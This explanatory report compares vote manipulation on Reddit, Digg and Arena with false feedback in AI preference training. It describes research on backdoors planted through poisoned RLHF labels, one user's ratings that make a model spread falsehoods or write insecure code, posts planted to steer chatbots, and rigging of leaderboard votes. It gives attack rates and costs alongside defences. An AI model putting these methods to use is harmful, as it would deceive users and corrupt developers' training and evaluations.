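Reversing votes after a day works better on Stack Exchange than it would on Reddit. An answer to a programming question may attract readers for years, so a day at the wrong place on the page matters little. On Reddit, most of a post's audience has already seen it by then. A developer who has collected preference labels but not yet trained on them is in a situation closer to Stack Exchange's, since a bad label does no harm until training starts.

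### The 2016 recalculation and the cost of secrecy

In December 2016 Reddit announced that it had recounted the votes on its old posts and comments. Over eleven years it had accumulated many rules against cheating and brigading, and it had found that some mainly held scores down artificially. It dropped the outdated rules and replaced the old scores. The scores of popular posts rose so much that the site began to abbreviate those above 10,000.

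This was a problem for researchers who had relied on the old scores. Mills had written that a post's score accurately reflected the votes cast. Glenski and colleagues had reported Reddit's assurance that scores, unlike the fuzzed totals, were always accurate. Their experiment ended nearly three years before the recalculation, so the 2,000-point score they used to mark a very successful post may have represented well over 2,000 net votes.

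Their main comparison probably survives, because Reddit applied the same rules to posts with and without a fake vote. But if those rules compressed high scores, the true average gain could differ from the 11% they measured. They also couldn't know whether Reddit had silently cancelled some of the votes their program cast. If it had, their estimate of the effect of a vote that counts would be too low.

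Mills avoided part of this problem by getting a month of unfuzzed voting records directly from Reddit. Few outsiders have such access, and other ways of checking the site have become harder. In 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, from everything except its homepage. Willison (2025) quotes Reddit's explanation that AI companies had been taking its data from the archive. The block also prevents researchers from using new archived copies to see how a post's score changed over time.

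Some secrecy is justified, because cheats who knew the exact threshold for suspicion could stay below it. But a site could reveal how often it cancels votes by mistake, or let independent researchers examine its records in confidence, without publishing its rules. Without such information, users and dataset builders have to trust that the site's scores are right. In 2016, Reddit concluded that many of its own scores had been wrong.

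### Reddit's defences in 2026

Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, reports that Reddit's systems were revoking close to 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to figures the company published on 6 July 2026. Social Media Today specifies that these were votes on posts. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, had already given this number in June in a post covered by PPC Land. Mills counted about 111,000 votes a day across the whole site in March 2009, so Reddit now revokes about 18 times as many votes a day as it received then.

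Reddit also said it had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter and had reduced users' exposure to them by 20%. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares that exposure with a year earlier, while Chen compares it with the previous three months. Reddit's systems check accounts at sign-up, and language models then look for what the company calls "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior".

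These figures measure what Reddit caught, so they can't show how much it missed. A rise in cancelled votes could mean better detection, more cheating or both. Reddit credits better tools for the growth in detected spam and says there was no meaningful increase in spam overall, but it hasn't published a way for outsiders to test that.

Computer scientists call the creation of many false identities a Sybil attack. John Douceur of Microsoft Research, who introduced the term in 2002, argued that such attacks are almost always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. Reddit took on a small part of that role in March 2026, when it announced that it would ask users of suspicious accounts to prove they were human. It had been removing about 100,000 accounts a day, according to PPC Land.

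Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* describes Reddit's new rules, under which permitted automated accounts carry an "[App]" label and people can pass a human check without revealing who they are. According to Dataconomy, the methods include passkeys stored on a device, Face ID and World ID, a system co-founded by Sam Altman. Age-check laws in some countries and American states may require government identification, which Reddit prefers to avoid. An account that fails the human check may lose some access.

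Reddit requires the check only from accounts it suspects. This spares most honest users the trouble and the privacy risk, but a fake account that avoids suspicion is never checked. A passkey can show that a person has unlocked a device, but not that the person has only one account. Members of a brigade and people who sell their own votes can also pass the check, because they are human. Reddit also allows people to write posts with AI, so passing the check doesn't mean that a human wrote the text.

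Another privacy measure, a new option to hide an account's posting history, has made it harder for volunteer moderators to spot coordination. PPC Land reports that moderators complained in January 2025 about bot farms using it. Reddit's own software could still read the hidden histories, but moderators could not.

### Posts planted for chatbots

Cheats used to need a large audience on the site itself. Now that chatbots search Reddit for opinions and repeat them, a company can benefit from a post that few people read, as long as a chatbot finds it. The age term in the "hot" formula does little to prevent this, because a chatbot may retrieve a post long after it has left the front page.

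In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports on r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental ways to improve health. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been secretly posting there to influence chatbots' answers. Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, later covered research in which 13 words of text from a site like Reddit could often make an AI agent produce spam or a scam.

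The moderators responded by banning new posts on both subjects. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), members can now discuss them only in weekly threads. People with honest questions about these treatments can no longer start their own discussions because moderators can't reliably distinguish them from advertisers.

The restriction affects only one community. Mills argued that Reddit's division into subreddits limits damage in this way, because members can leave a subreddit that has gone wrong without losing the rest of the site. A chatbot that searches all of Reddit weakens this protection, since planted posts can reach people who have never visited the subreddit.

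### Digg's 2026 relaunch

Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought Digg in 2025 and opened the new version to the public in January 2026. According to Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, quoted by sdinfoserv in *Digg Relaunch Fails*, spammers immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and the first bots arrived within hours, with more to follow.

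9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* describes the trust signals and verification that Digg had planned as protection. By mid-March, Digg had taken the site offline and cut its staff to a small team. Mezzell said that AI agents and automated accounts had undermined its voting, and that a community platform loses its foundation "when you can't trust that the votes, the comments, and the engagement" are real.

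A new site is especially vulnerable because most of the defences described above rely on the history of accounts and votes. When nearly every account is a few weeks old, age and reputation can't separate honest users from bots, and the software has few past votes to learn normal behaviour from. Real votes are scarce too, so each fake one has more effect. Digg could have admitted people more slowly or required stronger proof of identity, but either choice would have slowed the growth it needed.

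*Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (Singh, 2026) reports that Digg closed both because of bots and because it had failed to win a place in the market against established platforms. Mezzell said that the company wasn't giving up and that Rose would return full-time in April to lead its rebuilding.

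## False feedback in training and on model leaderboards

A developer who trains a model on strangers' feedback, like a site that counts their votes, may receive dishonest input. Feedback poisoning means giving deliberately false feedback to change what a model learns. Paid labellers could do this, as could users who click thumbs up or down in a chat product. Visitors to public comparison sites can also change a model's rank by voting dishonestly. Most of the evidence comes from simulated attacks on small open models or on copies of past votes.

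### False labels in a paid dataset

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest labeller who wants a model to behave safely except when a prompt contains a secret word. The labeller writes some of the prompts and picks the better answer to each, as labellers did for Anthropic's 2022 data, but can't change anyone else's labels. Rando and Tramèr altered part of that data, about 42,500 comparisons of answers to harmful requests, and trained reward models on the result. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

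| Share of false labels | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

These 212 labels did so much damage because they all concerned prompts with the secret word. No honest labeller had seen such prompts, so there were no honest labels to outweigh the false ones. Random errors in 0.5% of labels would hardly have changed the reward model. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong.

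Changing the policy took far more false labels. After one pass of reinforcement learning, the secret word worked only when about 5% of the labels, roughly 2,100, were false. With a second pass, 3% was enough. A 3% share was also enough when all the false labels concerned murder, but then the effect hardly spread to other subjects. A 13-billion-parameter policy was no more resistant than a 7-billion-parameter one.

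Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small attacks because it already has to cope with labellers who often disagree. The attacker also cannot control the answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning and the reward model scores. Rando and Tramèr thought it might be impractical for an attacker to supply 5% of the labels. In a dataset of this size, though, 5% is 2,100 labels, which one busy labeller could supply. In a dataset of a million comparisons, it would be 50,000. They also assumed in their experiment that the developer reused the labellers' prompts in reinforcement learning and never checked the labels.

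DPO, which has no separate reward model, seems easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which 0.5% false data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour through DPO. It also describes a study in which flipping 0.3% of labels, chosen for their effect, manipulated a model. A planted behaviour can also be fairly harmless. In an experiment described in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), flipped labels made a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word.

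*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to mislead RLHF grows in proportion to the dataset's size, which gives developers of large datasets some protection. An attacker who can only flip existing labels has less freedom. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses how little label flipping is needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. But a larger dataset helps only if its honest labels address the same question as the false ones. For example, a million labels about cooking would not contradict 200 false labels about a secret word.

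*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists earlier defences for training on a fixed dataset, but they guard against random noise or a change in the kind of data rather than deliberate attacks. The method it lists against deliberate attacks is for models that keep collecting feedback as they train.

### One user's thumbs up and thumbs down

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user of a chat product could change the answers everyone else receives. Their simulated user could write prompts and rate answers, but the model wrote every answer. They mixed this user's ratings with a public preference dataset, which stood in for honest users, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

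After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them false, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of two-choice questions, depending on the prompts the user had written, up from 5% before training. For false financial headlines, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so again an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

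Adding honest ratings gave little protection. When 100 false ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the false ratings all pushed the model in one direction, while the honest ones concerned other things and so didn't counteract them. That may also be why their result looks so different from the 2025 proof, in which the attacker's task gets harder as the dataset grows.

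However, two-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it was. When Hillel and colleagues asked an open question about what the animal was, the model went back to its original answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them false. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. When trained with DPO, the model gave the false answer to only about 11% of two-choice questions and 5% of open ones. The effect under DPO is much weaker than in the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

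Code was the exception. With the usual 200 false ratings, the model wrote programs with a known security flaw in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can easily strengthen a habit the model already has, such as a common careless shortcut, but cannot easily replace what it knows.

They also placed the false statements directly in the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then repeated them in its answers to 93% of open-ended questions. Letting users rate only the model's own writing therefore gives real protection against false statements, but little against bad habits.

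The experiment shows that one persistent user could probably influence a small model trained on unfiltered ratings. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, whose developers use larger models, combine several reward signals and may filter the ratings. A developer could also cap how many ratings from one account enter the training data. With a cap of 10, a user would need ten accounts to get 100 false ratings into the data, so the developer would face the forum's problem of one person with many accounts.

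### How Arena collects votes

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models at random and shows their answers without names. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes. Hiding them keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote and makes it harder to favour a particular model on purpose.

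The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together. Each model gets one score for all its answers, whereas a reward model scores every answer separately. On the usual scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the time. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model appears in the ranking.

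Small gaps between neighbouring models are easy to close. A model that has won 55% of its 20,000 votes would need to raise that to about 56.4% to gain 10 points, which would take roughly 640 additional wins.

Model developers benefit greatly from a high rank, and the ranking is now also valuable to Arena. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. False votes would also damage the analyses Arena sells to companies.

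### How many votes it takes to move a model

Researchers at Google and several universities worked with Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They found that hiding models' names is not enough to prevent manipulation. Models' writing differs so much that software could determine with more than 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. The researchers then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes.

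It took 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there. Near the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 were enough to lift one from 129th to 125th. The paper says that a move of one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results include exceptions. Pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125 votes because that model already had over 77,000.

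These counts leave out most of the prompts a dishonest voter must submit. Arena chooses the models at random, so a voter who wants to promote one model must usually submit many prompts before it appears. Moving the fifth-ranked model to the top required 206,000 prompts in all, which would take one account more than five years at 100 prompts a day.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest voter could waste fewer prompts by also rigging votes between models other than the one they want to promote. These votes can affect that model's rank because Bradley-Terry scores are relative. In the paper's simulation, 20,000 rigged votes of this kind raised a model about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the voter rigged votes only when that model appeared. A model could rise 5 or 6 places even if the site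 never showed it.

The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the identity of every model. A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and software that had to guess the identities. In that test, the promoted models rose by an average of 3 to 5 places. Most of the models Min and colleagues tried to promote were also well below the top of the ranking, where a few places matter less to a developer.

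Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking. That is only mildly reassuring, since a careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else.

### Arena's countermeasures

Arena already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for suspicious voting patterns and discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena began adding log-ins and tests meant to distinguish people from bots. Log-ins may change who votes and how, because some people behave differently when they aren't anonymous.

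The researchers estimated that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts in their largest example. A company promoting its own model might pay much less, because it can recognise the model's answers from a record of everything the model writes.

Looking for unusual voters is less reliable. The software can compare a person's votes with the choices most people make, which catches someone who votes at random whenever the favoured model is absent but misses someone who follows the public ranking in those cases. The researchers therefore suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them can be detected. Reddit's "fuzzing" of its vote totals had a similar purpose and a similar drawback, since larger alterations catch more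 cheats but also give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

Min and colleagues tested another defence, which discards votes that contradict the expected result. At its strictest setting, it discarded a vote whenever the losing model was expected to win more than 70% of the time. A rigged model still rose 6 or 7 places. The filter also removes honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer, so errors in the ranking would take longer to correct.

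### What a false label can teach

Arena, like a forum, can delete rigged votes and recalculate its scores. False labels do wider harm, as a bias shared by labellers does, because the reward model generalises from them. If labellers mark down accurate answers about vaccines, the model learns to give all such answers lower scores, whereas a brigade that votes down one forum post about vaccines doesn't affect the ranking of the next.

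Rando and Tramèr saw RLHF generalise a false rule in this way. Once enough labels were false, the secret word made the model give harmful answers even on subjects that had not come up in training. The effect did not spread to new subjects when they trained models only to imitate the chosen answers, without reinforcement learning.

### Vetting labellers and dividing their work

Forums have trouble checking identities because they want millions of people to vote. Identity checks suit paid labelling much better, because a data company hires a limited number of labellers and can require proof of who they are. The checks are harder to apply to thumbs ratings and public comparison sites, which depend on large numbers of ordinary users. They also do not stop a real person who passes every check and then labels dishonestly, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

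Dividing the work gives more protection against a dishonest labeller. Rando and Tramèr note that one labeller could write the prompt and another could judge the answers. If 1% of labellers are dishonest and the developer assigns the work at random, a dishonest labeller's prompt reaches another dishonest labeller 1% of the time. The share of comparisons with both a planted prompt and a false label then falls from 1% to 0.01%, far below the 0.5% that damaged the reward models. Anthropic had not divided the work this way because a single labeller per prompt already gave good results.

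### Estimating how accurate each labeller is

Where some forums weight votes by reputation, a developer can estimate how often each labeller is right, even without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It alternates between two calculations, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out in full:

1. Assume that the current estimates of the labellers' accuracy are correct, and work out how likely each possible answer is to be the right one for every item.
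2. Assume that those probabilities are correct, and work out each labeller's accuracy again.

The software can start from majority votes and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. For example, one labeller with an estimated accuracy of 90% might prefer answer A, while two with 60% prefer B. The weight for A being better is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B seemed equally good beforehand, the chance that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although A lost the vote by two to one. In the second step, the first labeller gets credit for 0.8 of a correct label and the others for 0.2 each.

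The full method gives each labeller a separate error rate for each possible right answer. If the possible answers are "the first is better" and "the second is better", it can detect a labeller who favours whichever response comes second and give less weight to that person's votes for the second response.

A later extension, GLAD, also estimates how easy each item is. It multiplies the labeller's ability by the item's easiness and applies the logistic function to get the chance of a correct label. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1. This keeps the software from rating labellers as careless merely because they were assigned hard items.

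These methods need several people to label the same pairs, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair. In principle, a developer can instead compare each labeller's choices with those of the model in training. *RE-PO* (2025) lowers the estimated reliability of labellers whose choices keep conflicting with the model's current preferences. Even when the starting estimate for labellers was 99%, some ended up with clearly lower estimates. Those labellers may have been careless, but they may also have been right about something the model had not learned.

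### Why honest minorities lose influence

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every item has a right answer, which is reasonable for medical diagnoses or the subject of a photograph. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that a hidden true preference exists too. If people sincerely want different things, the method treats the smaller group's preferences as mistakes.

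In a hypothetical project, 30% of labellers prefer different answers from the other 70% on one question in five, perhaps about politics or how blunt an answer should be. On the other questions, both groups pick the answer the software scores as correct 95% of the time. On the disputed questions, the software scores the majority's answer as correct, and the minority picks it only 5% of the time. The minority's estimated accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

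With the weights log(p / (1 − p)), a member of the majority counts for 2.94 and a member of the minority for 1.21, so the minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to 15%. Its members lose influence on the disputed questions, where they simply disagree, and also on the other four-fifths, where they are as accurate as anyone else.

Removing labellers has the same effect, but more severely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) asks whether people who give many unexpected answers should be removed from a project, and finds that developers make such decisions in very different ways, often without explaining why.

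An alternative is to check whether labellers agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes four kinds of consistency check, including whether people give the same answer when they are asked again later, when the question is reworded and when the answers are reordered. Weighting labellers by consistency reduces the influence of those who choose at random, while letting people who consistently hold an unusual view keep their full weight. However, the checks require extra labels, and someone who lies consistently still passes them.

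### Labellers who act together

Forums search for accounts that vote together, and a developer can search for labellers who make the same mistakes. The Dawid-Skene method won't do this by itself. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) explains that the method assumes labellers err independently, given the right answer. If five of the nine people who label a set of pairs agree to give the same false answers, the method will rate those five as accurate and the honest four as inaccurate. The study started its calculation from 400 human-checked labels, which makes such a result less likely.

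A more direct test is to count shared errors. Two independent labellers who are each right 80% of the time should both be wrong on about 4% of pairs, or 20 out of 500. If they are both wrong on 80, their errors are not independent. The cause may be an ambiguous instruction, a chatbot they both consulted or a sincere opinion they share, so a developer can use the count to decide which labellers to investigate, but not to establish whether anyone cheated.

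Developers have an advantage over forums here because they decide who judges what, although Slashdot gets much the same protection by choosing moderators at random. If ten people in a pool of 1,000 conspire, and three randomly chosen labellers judge each pair, the conspirators will form a majority on only about 3 pairs in 10,000. With one label per pair, they would control 1% of the results. Buying one label per pair usually gives more information for the money, so protection against dishonest labellers is one of the better reasons to pay for several.

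### Hidden test questions

On some forums, moderators or other users review past decisions. Data companies can check labellers more cheaply by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Someone who clicks at random has a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 two-choice questions right, and a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20.

The test questions have to be clearer than ordinary ones, because on those an honest labeller with the 84% accuracy implied by InstructGPT's agreement rates would score below 8 out of 10 about a fifth of the time. But clear questions are also easy for a dishonest labeller to answer correctly. A labeller who lies about only one subject, which comes up in 1% of the test questions, has a 60% chance of answering 50 of them without seeing that subject. A labeller who adds a secret word to their own prompts will never see that word in a test.

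Ordinary users of a chat product haven't agreed to be tested, but a developer can test them without their noticing. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better overall, and uses their choices to estimate how carefully they judge. It then filters and weights their labels based on that estimate. The better model sometimes writes the worse answer, so a reliable estimate needs many choices. The method also gives lower estimates to people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

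### When software answers for the labeller

Software that answers in place of a paid participant undermines several of these checks. Velutharambath and colleagues' survey of researchers found signs that crowdworkers use chatbots for writing tasks, but it doesn't show how many online panel accounts are run entirely by software, or how many of those do preference labelling.

Such accounts would be hard to find with the methods above. A capable language model will pass most hidden test questions and can answer consistently over time. If many accounts use the same model, they will also agree with one another, and a Dawid-Skene calculation may rate them as the most accurate labellers. The developer would then give the most weight to labels that contain no human judgement. Shared errors would be the best clue, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same pairs. Proof of identity helps less,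 since a real person can register and then leave the work to software.

### Labellers who exaggerate

Some false feedback comes from people with a legitimate preference who overstate it. A voting or training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

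One of their examples has two labellers and two answers. In everyday terms, the first labeller cares only about humour and the second only about detail. Answer A scores 1/2 for each quality, while B scores 3/4 for humour and 0 for detail. If both labellers are honest, A gives them a combined satisfaction of 1 and B gives them 3/4, so the method chooses A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the method chooses B. The first labeller's satisfaction then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

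The first labeller's choices would not look suspicious or fail consistency checks, because they fit a coherent taste that somebody could have. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a single labeller who exaggerates can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

Ordinary RLHF also gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this to RLHF's resemblance to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many rivals each voter places below it. You can help your favourite by placing its strongest rival last, even if you think the rival is quite good. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers may also misreport to increase their pay or influence, while most methods that adjust labellers' weights over time assume that labellers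 are truthful. For example, a labeller whose weight depends on agreeing with the others does best by guessing what they will say.

A method that fully protects against false feedback can serve labellers poorly overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labellers, no strategyproof method (one in which no labeller can gain by lying) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. With 100 labellers, the guarantee is at most 1%. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. A rule that follows one person can ignore what everybody else wants, and a rule limited to two options can miss every good one. This is a worst-case limit, and most real groups of labellers agree far more than the proof assumes.

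Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method fits a separate reward function for each labeller and takes the median weight for each feature of an answer. If five people give brevity weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.4. If the last person instead claims a weight of 5, the mean rises to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. To allow for uncertainty, the method then scores each policy at the lowest value consistent with the labels.

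What a labeller can still gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels from each person. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, leaving out constants and a factor for how well the labels cover the possible answers. The first term falls as more people take part, but the second rises. To keep the second term steady when the number of labellers doubles, each of them has to supply four times as many labels, so the developer needs eight times as many in total.

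The guarantees also require that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can combine those features freely. A language model's answers don't meet those conditions neatly, and most labellers judge too few pairs to fit a separate reward function for each of them. Using the median can also leave a minority with no influence on the result. If 60% of people give a feature no weight and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.4 but the median is zero, even if everyone is truthful.

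## What the total means when voters disagree

Even when every vote is honest, the choice of a median, a mean, net votes or the Bradley-Terry model to combine votes can determine whose preferences count.

### Net votes and separate communities

Besides favouring items with large audiences, net votes let an item rank highly even if many people dislike it. A post with 5,200 upvotes and 4,200 downvotes has 1,000 net votes, so it ranks above a post of the same age that 900 people upvoted and nobody downvoted. On Hacker News, where readers can't downvote stories, the 4,200 objections wouldn't count.

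Sorting by the share of upvotes would put the second post first, but the share doesn't show which voters approve. If 80% of a site's voters hold one political view, a comment that only they like can get 80% approval.

Reddit avoids some of these contests by letting each community vote separately. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers like only football posts, the other 400 like only chess posts, and everyone upvotes what they like and downvotes the rest. On a shared page, each football post gets 200 net votes and each chess post gets −200. In separate subreddits, they get 600 and 400, and both groups have a page they enjoy. The drawback, which matters more for politics than for chess, is that a post no longer has to appeal to anyone outside its community.

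Developers who train one reward model on everybody's labels are in the position of the shared page.

### Why a fitted reward behaves like a Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all labellers share one set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when labellers' scores differ, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which depends on how many rivals each person places below an answer.

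The proof assumes an idealised case with unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score without affecting the others. Under those conditions, the best-fitting model correctly predicts each answer's share of wins. An answer that wins more often against randomly chosen rivals therefore gets a higher reward, regardless of which voters prefer it.

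Suppose three voters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. The table also shows the rewards that fit best if developers collect the same number of labels on each pair, with C's reward set to 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda points | Fitted reward |
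|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 2 | 0 |

A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B gets the highest reward because every voter prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually does so 40% of the time. A policy that starts with the three answers equally likely and trains on these rewards at β = 5 would choose B 82% of the time.

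If the developer leaves C out, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A leads by ln(60/40), or 0.41, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

This can happen even when C is still among the answers. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool, B comes out ahead only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, so C's share can be accidental. In a pool of ten answers, B wins if four are versions of C, but A wins if only one is.

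Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many other answers are similar to it. But the developer must first decide how to measure similarity, and different measures can produce different rewards.

A forum doesn't have this problem in the same form, because readers vote on each post separately. Adding a third post doesn't necessarily change how many readers like the first two, though it may take some of their attention.

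Developers can also change the winner by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The result then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, so A wins with two victories to B's one. This step changes the voting rule, even if developers intend it only to remove noise.

Real reward models depart from the theorem because all their scores depend on the same weights. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even if every labeller prefers the first. This cannot happen with a plain Borda count. It can happen in a reward model because most of the labels may concern other differences between answers, and the weights that fit those labels best can rank this pair wrongly.

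### The case for a single reward

B may well be the better choice, since all five voters rank it first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to select compromises that no group strongly opposes, which is a sensible aim for a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer. Critics object that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

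A single reward can also rank answers by average satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it does so if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. This assumption is plausible for differences in mood or attention, but it fails when a particular answer matters enormously to one group.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning it lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

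Forum votes don't measure strength of feeling either, but forum users can choose not to vote. Wealthier readers might scroll past a comment about the grant while poorer readers upvote it. Paid labellers have to choose, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving strong preferences more weight could end up serving the people with the most extreme views. Kagrecha and colleagues found that when each person only chooses between two options, methods more elaborate than a simple total barely reduced the number of people needed.

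### How far average satisfaction can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction a training method can lose when people differ. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people could end up, on average, half as satisfied as they might have been.

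They rate each person's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(s × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B))

Here s measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At s = 5, a person who rates one answer 1 and another 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Suppose 20% of people rate answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 80% rate A at 0 and B at 0.1. At s = 5, the first group nearly always chooses A, and the second chooses B 62% of the time. A wins about 50% of the comparisons (0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%). The labels show a tie, but average satisfaction is 0.20 with A and 0.08 with B.

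More labels of this kind wouldn't help. The logistic function flattens out at the top, so a preference ten times as strong can't produce ten times as large a lead. Gölz and colleagues proved that when there are many possible answers and each person judges one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

At s = 1 this is 1.08, so the best method can guarantee 92% of the achievable satisfaction. At s = 5 it is 2.53, and the guarantee falls to 39%.

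RLHF does worse. If the policy can move freely from its starting point, the only proven limit on RLHF's distortion is the square of that figure, or 6.4 at s = 5. If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as in ordinary training, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s.

The exponential case depends on which answers people compared. If nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives, the rewards will fit those comparisons well but may misjudge the two answers that the policy can realistically choose between. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed s. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena fits its ranking the same way and shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its choice of pairs could affect which model comes first.

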